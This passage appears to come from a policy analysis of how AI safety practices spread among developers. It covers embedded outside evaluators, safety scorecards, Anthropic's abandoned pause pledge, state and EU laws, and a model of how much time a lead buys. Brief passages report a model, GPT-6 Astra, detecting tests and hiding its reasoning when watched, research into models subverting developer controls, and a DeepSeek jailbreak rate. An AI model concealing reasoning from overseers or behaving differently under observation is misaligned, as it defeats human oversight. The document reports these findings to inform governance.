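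Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access on 15 October, 33 days after the promise, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

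OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise, but on narrower terms:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two have provisionally agreed on a separate test of its monitors.
- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
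- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused. In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

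Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. That seems right. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise the same day and agreed to a limited version about a month after Anthropic's evaluators started. By the end of November, it still had not matched the access Anthropic gave its evaluators.

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had led the July 2025 paper on monitoring reasoning. They believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says his former colleagues are now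 afraid to speak.

An assessment METR published on 5 November shows what deep access can reveal. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also judged that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so readers can't check the estimate.

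Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. He also said this work began well before the September promise and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The work therefore shows what good access can achieve, but it isn't a result of the new programme.

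### Why some techniques spread faster

How quickly competitors adopt a safety technique might depend on whether it improves the product, how much it costs, whether its details are public, and whether outsiders can see who uses it.

| Technique | Improves the product? | Safety cost | Details public? | Use visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Yes, greatly | Very low | Yes | Yes |
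| Published framework | No | Low until a model crosses a threshold | Yes | The document is, compliance mostly isn't |
| Biological safeguards | No | Moderate, and falling | Partly | Yes, by testing |
| Reasoning kept out of rewards | Not directly | Uncertain, could grow | Yes | No |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Risk of leaks and bad publicity | Partly | Partly |

Commercial benefit best explains how widely a technique spreads. Human feedback, which improves products, is the only one of the five techniques that leading developers in both countries adopted without a promise, law or summit to encourage them. Commercial benefit explains speed less well, because the biological safeguards spread faster among the leading American companies without improving their products.

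Expense and the risk of exposing secrets seem to affect how fully a company adopts a safety technique more than how quickly. Meta took 16 months to adopt a framework, though writing one is cheap for a company of its size. OpenAI accepted outside evaluators quickly but withheld the kinds of access that could expose the most secrets, and several companies published frameworks long before those frameworks required anything expensive.

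Publishing the details of a technique helps rivals adopt it, but a lack of published details rarely stops them. A rival could follow the advice on reasoning after reading one sentence, and frameworks are public by definition. Publication could save months with classifiers, though, because a developer needs suitable examples to train one and a lot of testing to make it reliable.

Companies tend to be quicker to adopt the parts of a safety practice that others can see. The Seoul signatories could show that they had a document, and most of the large ones produced it by the deadline. It was harder to tell whether a company had kept its model's reasoning out of the training rewards. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguard at a similar cost, but only if it has strong evidence that the safeguard exists.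 An evaluator who works with several companies could supply that evidence without revealing how the safeguard works.

Five cases are too few to separate these causes properly. Outside pressure also matters, and a deadline or a scandal can evidently make companies act faster than a well-written paper can. The companies made their promises about evaluators after the accidents of summer 2026, when they badly needed to restore trust.

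### Chinese and open-weight developers

Chinese developers adopted human feedback quickly after ChatGPT succeeded, but they have been slower to adopt safety frameworks. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, promised in Seoul to publish one and missed the deadline. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments that included testing for dangerous behaviour. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed framework for frontier risks in July 2025, 22 months after Anthropic's. The laboratory is a state-backed research institute, so its framework doesn't bind China's leading AI companies.

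Tests suggest that these commitments have had a limited effect on some models. In September 2025, CAISI reported that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in the comparison, but anyone can repeat the test on DeepSeek's model because its weights are public.

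Open-weight models are unusually easy to check from outside. METR has tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without either company's involvement. But outsiders can't tell from published weights how a developer trained a model, which stronger models it keeps internally, or how well it monitors them.

Open weights also limit which safeguards a developer can use. A company that runs its own model can place a classifier between the model and the customer, but anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifier out. The developer therefore has to build protection into the model itself, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. OpenAI did some of this for the open-weight gpt-oss models it released in August 2025. Before the release, it also tried to retrain them for harmful uses to see how dangerous they could become.

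*Five Things* (2026), a newsletter about biodefence, describes a RAND test of several models on biological tasks. Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 was the most successful open-weight model, and the newsletter's author found it alarmingly good. In terms of the Company A example, these developers gained the capability within months but can't adopt the safeguard that the leading American companies rely on.

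### What the scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, grades companies in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, it used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on 33 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Independent experts then graded each company. SaferAI, a French non-profit, assesses only how well a company identifies, analyses and controls its risks.

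| Developer | Safety Index, July 2025 | Safety Index, December 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | D | 18% |
| Z.ai | F | D | not rated |
| DeepSeek | F | D | not rated |

Both scorecards rank Anthropic first, but they differ on Meta and Google. Meta had published a fairly detailed framework, and this helps it more in SaferAI's scorecard than in the other, which also counts safety research and openness. Neither scorecard measures how safe a company's models are.

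The improvement by Z.ai and DeepSeek is also hard to interpret, because the institute changed some indicators between the two editions. Its grades depend partly on how much a company discloses. OpenAI, for instance, reported in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers had received both early and final versions of o3. A company that did the same without disclosing it might receive a lower grade. The institute also campaigns for slower AI development, although its use of outside experts reduces the risk of bias.

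### The weakened pause pledge

Rivals may also copy a company that abandons a safety commitment. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. It made a narrow exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

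Google and OpenAI added similar exceptions four and six months after Anthropic's wider one, about as quickly as they adopted safeguards. In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its framework to make some of its measures depend on whether others adopted them. That April, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic dropped the pause commitment altogether on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explained that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this hadn't happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense “if competitors are blazing ahead”, as quoted in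 PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also blamed governments for putting competitiveness before safety, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Anthropic gave another reason that has less to do with rivals. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger very expensive protections or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to do so. The new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but it now only recommends that the industry as a whole adopt the security needed to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

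Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to begin with strong future protections and would lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If three equally matched companies all followed the old rule, each would start with strong protections and have no reason to drop them. Under the new rule, each would wait for the others to strengthen theirs, and none would move first. But under the old rule, one careless competitor could release all the others from their promises.

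Critics saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, worrying that a report admitting unacceptable risk would attract much less attention than a pause, and that other companies would weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return. They later viewed the change more favourably because they had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic wouldn't follow.

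Events since then partly support them. Anthropic's stoppages in the summer of 2026 and its delay in November show that it can slow down without a formal pledge, and Mathur reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. But Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long, and a pledge matters most when a company would rather not stop.

The commitment may matter sooner than Anthropic expected. Its new policy has a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR,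 thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the main threshold too.

It is uncertain whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold in its policy. METR estimates a twofold acceleration, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, but its baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, which isn't the period in Anthropic's definition. If Anthropic accepts that it has crossed the threshold, its policy commits it to pursue goals for better security and monitoring and to publish an externally reviewed report. The policy no longer commits the company to stop training if it can't meet those goals.

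## Would companies or governments make a safety technique compulsory?

Governments have made a few safety practices compulsory, but mostly ones that cost companies little, such as publishing a safety framework. California became able to enforce that requirement 27 months after Anthropic published the first framework. No American law yet requires frontier developers to use a particular technical safeguard. Insurers, customers and cloud providers could demand one, but they have rarely tried.

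### What a mandate changes

A developer that alone adopts a costly safeguard loses ground to all its rivals. If a mandate makes some of those rivals use the safeguard too, the developers it covers bear the same cost and keep their relative positions, but they still lose ground to any rival outside the mandate.

Suppose Companies A, B and C each need 20 months to build the same model. B starts five months after A, and C twelve months after A. Using a checker to review the AI's work lengthens a project by a tenth, or two months.

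| Who uses the checker | A's lead over B | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 months | 12 months |
| A alone | 3 months | 10 months |
| A and B, under a law that doesn't reach C | 5 months | 10 months |
| All three | 5 months | 12 months |

An American law would resemble the case in the third row. It would bind the companies that put the most pressure on each other. The three leading companies have recently been weeks or a few months apart, while the best Chinese models have trailed them by about seven months.

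Using his model of the takeoff period, Gan estimates that a rule binding all three racing labs would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. If only one lab cuts capability research from 50 per cent of its computing power to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. A voluntary pledge to do what the rule requires would not last in the model, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

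### Compulsion without a law

Private organisations can make a technique compulsory for companies that depend on them to do business. Since 2004, Visa, Mastercard and other card networks have shared a standard for protecting customers' card details. A shop that ignores it risks fines and can lose the right to take cards. No organisation has that kind of power over AI developers.

The AI industry's standards are voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes guidance for its members. Companies can also be certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it doesn't prescribe safeguards for dangerous models.

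Competitors who set standards together also take a legal risk. The companies that signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement, plan to meet regularly to do so, and Gan notes that this may raise antitrust concerns. The US Justice Department weighs the benefits of genuine standards work against its harms instead of treating it as automatically illegal. It is less clear how a court would treat an agreement to slow down research.

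Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for advanced AI. To make a technique compulsory, such a body would need a penalty that developers feared. Refusing a certificate would hurt a developer only if governments, customers or chip suppliers required one.

Customers can require safeguards in their contracts, and many large businesses already ask software suppliers for proof of data security. But a bank has more reason to care whether a model leaks its records than whether it helps a stranger make a weapon. A powerful customer can also press a developer to weaken its safeguards, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused to drop two limits on the use of its models.

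Insurers have made safety equipment standard before. American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, which tested electrical goods. But many insurers have preferred to avoid the risks of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, ties insurance to an audit, but it covers the AI agents that businesses use, not the training of frontier models. A catastrophe could also cost more than any insurer could pay, so premiums would give developers too little reason to prevent one.

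Liability law could give insurers more influence. Under California's SB 813, if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the fact that it had an audit under the law is “relevant to, but not conclusive of,” the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A developer that skipped the audit might have a weaker defence, and its insurer might charge more.

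Cloud providers and chip makers have the most direct power to require a safety technique, because few developers can train a leading model without them. Nvidia, for example, imposed a condition on some of its customers after a scandal over chip sales to China, announcing that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips are (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress was threatening stricter export rules at the time, so the decision was not purely private. Suppliers would find it harder to impose conditions on the leading labs, because Google makes its own chips and the biggest cloud companies would have to cut off labs they have invested in. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

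### What the law required by December 2026

| Measure | Main requirement | Whom it binds | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest general-purpose models | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Any company that offers such a model in the EU | August 2026 for fines; the duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Frontier developers; the framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million | January 2026 |
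| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Independence and registration of AI auditors | Auditors | January 2029 for registration |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework, register, report incidents faster | Mostly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties to California's, plus independent audits | Frontier developers | The law takes effect in January 2027 |
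| China's generative AI rules | Safety assessment and registration before launch | Services open to the public in mainland China | August 2023 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside auditor, board oversight | Six companies that signed | Never, because it is voluntary |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into line with the rules.

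A code of practice published in July 2025 offers developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter commit to writing a safety framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

The EU has amended the Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Those rules cover uses such as recruitment and medical devices, so the delay doesn't free frontier developers from their duties for general-purpose models.

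California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a framework, according to CalMatters' copy of the official digest. The law goes further than the voluntary promises did because the state can penalise a company that fails to follow its own framework. BillTrack50 (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales for a company at the law's revenue threshold of $500 million. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least 3 per cent.

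A company can still keep its most demanding promises out of the document the law requires. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, it dropped the policy's commitment to pause, and SB 53 did not prevent this.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 do not require AI companies to undergo audits, according to Mondaq, though CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives the impression that the state now does. SB 813 lets auditors apply for a state credential, and AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from doing certain work starting in 2029. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2026, then ordered officials to carry out parts of them about a year early. He also asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing credentialed auditors inside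 frontier companies and on a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must also send the state a summary, currently every quarter, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These summaries could matter a great deal if companies don't release their strongest models. Illinois goes further by requiring independent compliance audits.

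Congress has not passed a comparable law. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the auditors would have full access to a company's records, staff and systems, and that fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft would stop states from regulating how companies build AI for three years.

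The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to add audits for AI that helps build new AI. But Democrats will have 56 of the Senate's 100 seats and would need 67 votes there to overturn a presidential veto. Trump has resisted new safety rules, so a strong federal mandate seems unlikely soon without his support or a serious accident.

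China regulates the public launch of AI services more tightly than America does. A company must assess a chatbot's safety and register it with the authorities before offering it to the public. Under official guidance from 2024, the model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions. Most of the risks listed in the guidance concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct. The rules don't apply to a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, so they do little to reduce dangers that arise before release.

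The White House Accord covers some of those dangers. It asks companies to monitor models during training and after release, and to make sure they don't break into other systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Trump called the Accord morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could comply with checks of very different quality.

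In December the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also “will aim” to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. There is no fine for missing either date, though a company that does so will face embarrassment.

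### How long a mandate takes

For published safety frameworks, the mandate lag starts with Anthropic's.

| Event | Date | Months since first use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes the first framework | 19 September 2023 | 0 |
| A California senator introduces SB 1047, which would require a written safety protocol | 7 February 2024 | 5 |
| Newsom signs SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 24 |
| California can enforce SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 27 |
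| New York can enforce the RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 39 |

The mandate lag was therefore 27 months in California and will be 39 in New York. Most of the wait in California was political. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and its supporters had to start again with a weaker bill, SB 53. Steptoe notes that SB 53 leaves out the outside audits and kill switch included in earlier proposals. The bill was introduced in January 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), but its sponsor added the duty to publish a framework only in July. It became law less than three months later.

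In New York, almost half the lag came after the legislature voted. It passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. She signed the final version in March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers then had nine more months to prepare.

By the time California could enforce its law, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks voluntarily, so the law didn't speed up adoption among them. Its main value is that they now risk a fine if they withdraw or ignore their frameworks.

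Some governments can act much faster. China's rules for generative AI took effect eight and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, because regulators issued them without waiting for a new law. In June 2026, about two months after Anthropic revealed how well Claude Mythos could hack, Trump ordered a system for the government to examine frontier models before release, though the system is voluntary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

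A framework was also easy to require, because it takes little work to write and 16 companies had already promised one in Seoul. A technique that slows a model down or drives customers away would probably meet more resistance. Anthropic first used its stronger safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025, and more than 18 months later none of the American laws described here requires them by name.

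Car seat belts took far longer. Volvo began fitting the modern three-point belt in August 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent freely. The United States required new cars to have shoulder belts in the front from January 1968, more than eight years later. But many drivers didn't wear them. The Australian state of Victoria began requiring people to wear seat belts in December 1970, 11 years after Volvo introduced its belt, and New York became the first American state to do so in December 1984, 25 years after.

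California's 27 months looks quick beside these figures, but publishing a safety framework is more like installing seat belts in cars than getting drivers to wear them. SB 53 tries to require both, since a developer must also follow the framework it publishes. A police officer can see whether a driver is wearing a belt, but the state can enforce this requirement only if it can find out what happens inside the company, and SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit.

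### Why compulsory safety need not slow a race

A law can make AI safer without making it arrive later. Gan argues that the Accord would have no effect on speed, because it doesn't limit how much computing power a lab spends on capability research. Each lab would still gain as much from finishing a month earlier, so it would be no more willing to accept delay. Turning the Accord's audits into law would not change that incentive.

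Gan then considers what would happen if audits made every lab spend more on safety.

| Computing power for safety | Racing labs' share for capability research | Probability of catastrophe when racing | Probability under a common rule on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent reduces the risk from 75 to 53.6 per cent. But the labs respond by racing faster. Once they know more about safety, another month of delay prevents less harm, so they have less reason to wait.

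This faster racing cancels part of the benefit. In Gan's model, labs with a safety share of 25 per cent learn about safety 1.6 times as fast. If they kept capability research at 50 per cent, his formulas imply that the risk would be about 46 per cent. The model's actual figure is 53.6 per cent, so they lose roughly a quarter of the improvement. The takeoff period also shortens from 18 months to about 16, so the rule brings AI sooner as well as making it safer.

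The size of this effect is uncertain. The labs in Gan's model use 25 per cent of their computing power for safety and 75 per cent for capability research, which leaves none for customers. Real companies need income from customers, so they probably couldn't speed up that much. Gan says that his model doesn't measure how well audits and monitoring work. An auditor who found a serious flaw might prevent an accident even if the company spent no more on safety research.

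Economists have argued about a similar effect with seat belts. Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that drivers who felt safer would drive more dangerously and cancel the benefit of safety rules. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) later found that American seat belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving. That is encouraging, but racing labs have more to gain from speed than drivers do, because a lab that finishes first could win a market.

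To slow the race, a government would have to limit capability research itself or remove the reward for finishing first, and no law in force does either.

### Objections to mandates

A law can force companies to use a technique before engineers have made it good enough. American regulators made this mistake with seat belts. Many cars of the 1974 model year wouldn't start until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the system, partly because a bag of shopping on the passenger seat could set it off, and in 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring it.

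AI safety techniques change even faster. Within about a year, Anthropic removed nearly all the extra computing its early filters against biological misuse had needed. A law requiring the first design would have made every company run an obsolete system. The EU had a related problem when it set dates for its high-risk rules before the technical standards companies needed were ready. It then had to postpone one set of rules by 16 months and another by 12.

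SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this by letting each company choose its own methods, but a company can then write an undemanding framework and still comply. Independent audits don't fully solve the problem, because an auditor who checks whether a company follows its framework may have no power to say that the framework is too weak. It would be better to require a result, such as a minimum time that a safeguard must withstand skilled testers, and to review that requirement often. The federal draft's audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, which would at least force a review.

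Another objection is that rules protect large companies from small ones. Privacy law provides good evidence for this. After the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market became about 17 per cent more concentrated, according to research by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg. Small suppliers lost more business than Google did. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the same argument about AI from critics, who warn that a slowdown could entrench the leading labs just as others are trying to catch up.

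The American laws reduce this danger by reserving their most expensive duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The companies' behaviour is mixed evidence for the theory that leading labs welcome rules that hinder others. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, which fits the theory, but it also lists several industry groups as opponents. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, accusing OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states. OpenAI would have little reason to do that if it expected audits to protect it. The objection is therefore weak against the current laws, but it would be much stronger against a freeze on new frontier models, which would leave today's leaders in place.

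The Trump administration's main worry is that a mandate would make America lose ground to China. The present laws have little effect on America's lead, since writing reports uses almost no computing power. If a mandate took 10 per cent of every American developer's computing power away from research, the square-root rule used earlier implies that research would run about 5 per cent more slowly, and American companies would lose about three weeks a year. China has been about seven months behind on average, so it would take more than ten years to catch up through this slowdown alone.

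American laws can also bind some foreign rivals. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models that anyone, including a Chinese company, develops, deploys or operates in New York. The EU's rules similarly apply to any company that offers a model there. But neither can easily control an open-weight model that people download, or one that a Chinese company keeps in its own laboratory.

China's launch rules also place some burden on its companies, but mainly on their public chatbots. An American rule on internal research would affect the work that decides who builds transformative AI first. If such a rule halved the pace of that research, China could close a seven-month gap in about 14 months. To impose a limit that strict, a government would need China to accept one too, and would need some way to check that China was complying.

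## How much time does a lead give the leading developer?

The leading developer has at most the time its nearest rival needs to catch up. Recent leads among the top American companies have lasted from two weeks to just under four months, and America's lead over China has averaged about seven months. This time makes AI safer only if the leader finishes its safety work before rivals catch up and they adopt the results soon afterwards.

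### How to calculate the window

Suppose a developer reaches a dangerous capability in month 0 and doesn't use it until it has a safety technique that works. Three intervals then matter:

- L is the leader's lead in months.
- S is the number of months the leader needs to make the capability safe.
- A is the rival's adoption lag in months, whether it adopts the technique by choice or because a law requires it.

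The leader starts using the capability in month S, and its rival reaches the capability in month L. If S is less than L, the leader starts first and keeps its place. The rival adopts the technique in month S + A. If it doesn't wait until then to use the capability, it runs it unprotected for S + A − L months, or for no time if that figure is zero or negative.

| Case | L | S | A | Rival's unprotected months |
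|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Rival adopts the technique quickly | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| One month off A | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| One month added to L | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| One month off S | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The rival's unprotected period shrinks by a month if A is a month shorter, because it ends sooner, or if L is a month longer, because it starts later. Shortening A is often easier. A developer can do that by publishing the technique, sharing code or lending engineers, while lengthening its lead requires speeding up its own research or slowing down its rival's. Cutting a month from S shortens the rival's unprotected period by the same amount and also lets the leader start a month sooner.

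Amodei describes another way to shorten A in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them, though he thinks the effects are usually good.

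The measured lags give worse results than those in the table. Suppose S is three months. If an American rival is two months behind and takes five months to adopt the technique, it runs unprotected for six months. A Chinese developer that is seven months behind and takes 18 months to adopt it runs unprotected for 14 months. If the American rival instead waits for a law that takes 27 months, as California's law on safety frameworks did, it runs unprotected for 28 months.

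A leader that needs longer than its lead has a harder choice. If L is 1, S is 3 and A is 6, the rival runs unprotected for eight months whatever the leader does. The leader can wait and lose first place, or start using the capability in month 1 and run unprotected for two months. Waiting is safer for everyone else, but the leader bears the whole commercial cost.

### Several rivals, early work and techniques that don't transfer

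Most leaders have more than one rival. Suppose S is three months, Company B is four months behind and adopts the technique after one month, and Company C is seven months behind and adopts it after 18. B never runs unprotected, but C runs unprotected from month 7 to month 21. The nearest rival limits how long the leader can wait, but the danger lasts until the slowest adopter has the technique.

A developer can also start safety work before it reaches the capability. If it finishes the work two months before then, S is −2, and a rival that is four months behind and has a six-month adoption lag is protected from the start. But early work may be inefficient. Amodei compares trying to solve the alignment problems of 2023's models with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If six months of early work replaced two months of later work, S would fall from 3 to 1, and the rival's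 unprotected period would fall from five months to three.

Rivals also do safety research, as OpenAI probably did for its safeguards against biological misuse. If a rival can develop its own technique within two months of reaching a capability, it goes without protection for at most two months, even if adopting the leader's technique would have taken longer.

Some techniques don't transfer at all. A method of reading one model's internal workings may fail on a model with a different design, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove an external filter. In these cases A is infinite, so no lead is long enough. A longer lead still postpones the danger, which gives hospitals and software companies more time to prepare, but the danger lasts just as long once it begins.

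The leader can also be wrong about S. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If a leader stops its safety work in month 3 when the problem needed six months, it unknowingly operates without adequate protection, and so does every rival that copies the technique.

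Uncertainty about S increases the expected time a rival runs unprotected, even when the average estimate of S is right. Suppose L is 4 months and A is 1 month. If S is certain to be 3 months, the rival runs unprotected for no time. If S is equally likely to be 1 or 5 months, its average is still 3, but the rival runs unprotected for two months when S is 5 and for no time when S is 1, an average of one month.

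### Why the same lead becomes a larger gap

A three-month lead matters more when AI is improving quickly. In Gan's baseline, the takeoff period ends after 18 months with AI that surpasses human experts in every field. The leader takes about 15 months to get halfway to that level and three to cover the rest. The table, calculated from his formulas, shows a rival that follows the same path three months later.

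| Month | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 0% | 4 points |
| 9 | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| 15 | 49% | 29% | 20 points |
| 18 | 100% | 49% | 51 points |

The rival is always three months behind, so the leader's window stays the same. But by month 18 the leader has AI that is better than any human expert, while its rival is only about halfway to that level on Gan's index. The index's units are arbitrary, so this doesn't mean the leader is twice as powerful, but its position is much stronger than a three-month lead would give it today.

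Acceleration can also shorten a lead. Suppose the leader is ahead because of a discovery worth 20 points on the index. A rival needs about three months to gain those points in the middle of the path, but only about three weeks at the end. But if adoption still takes six months because engineers and managers have to agree to it, a technique that first works in month 12 reaches the rival in month 18, when the leader's AI has already surpassed every human expert.

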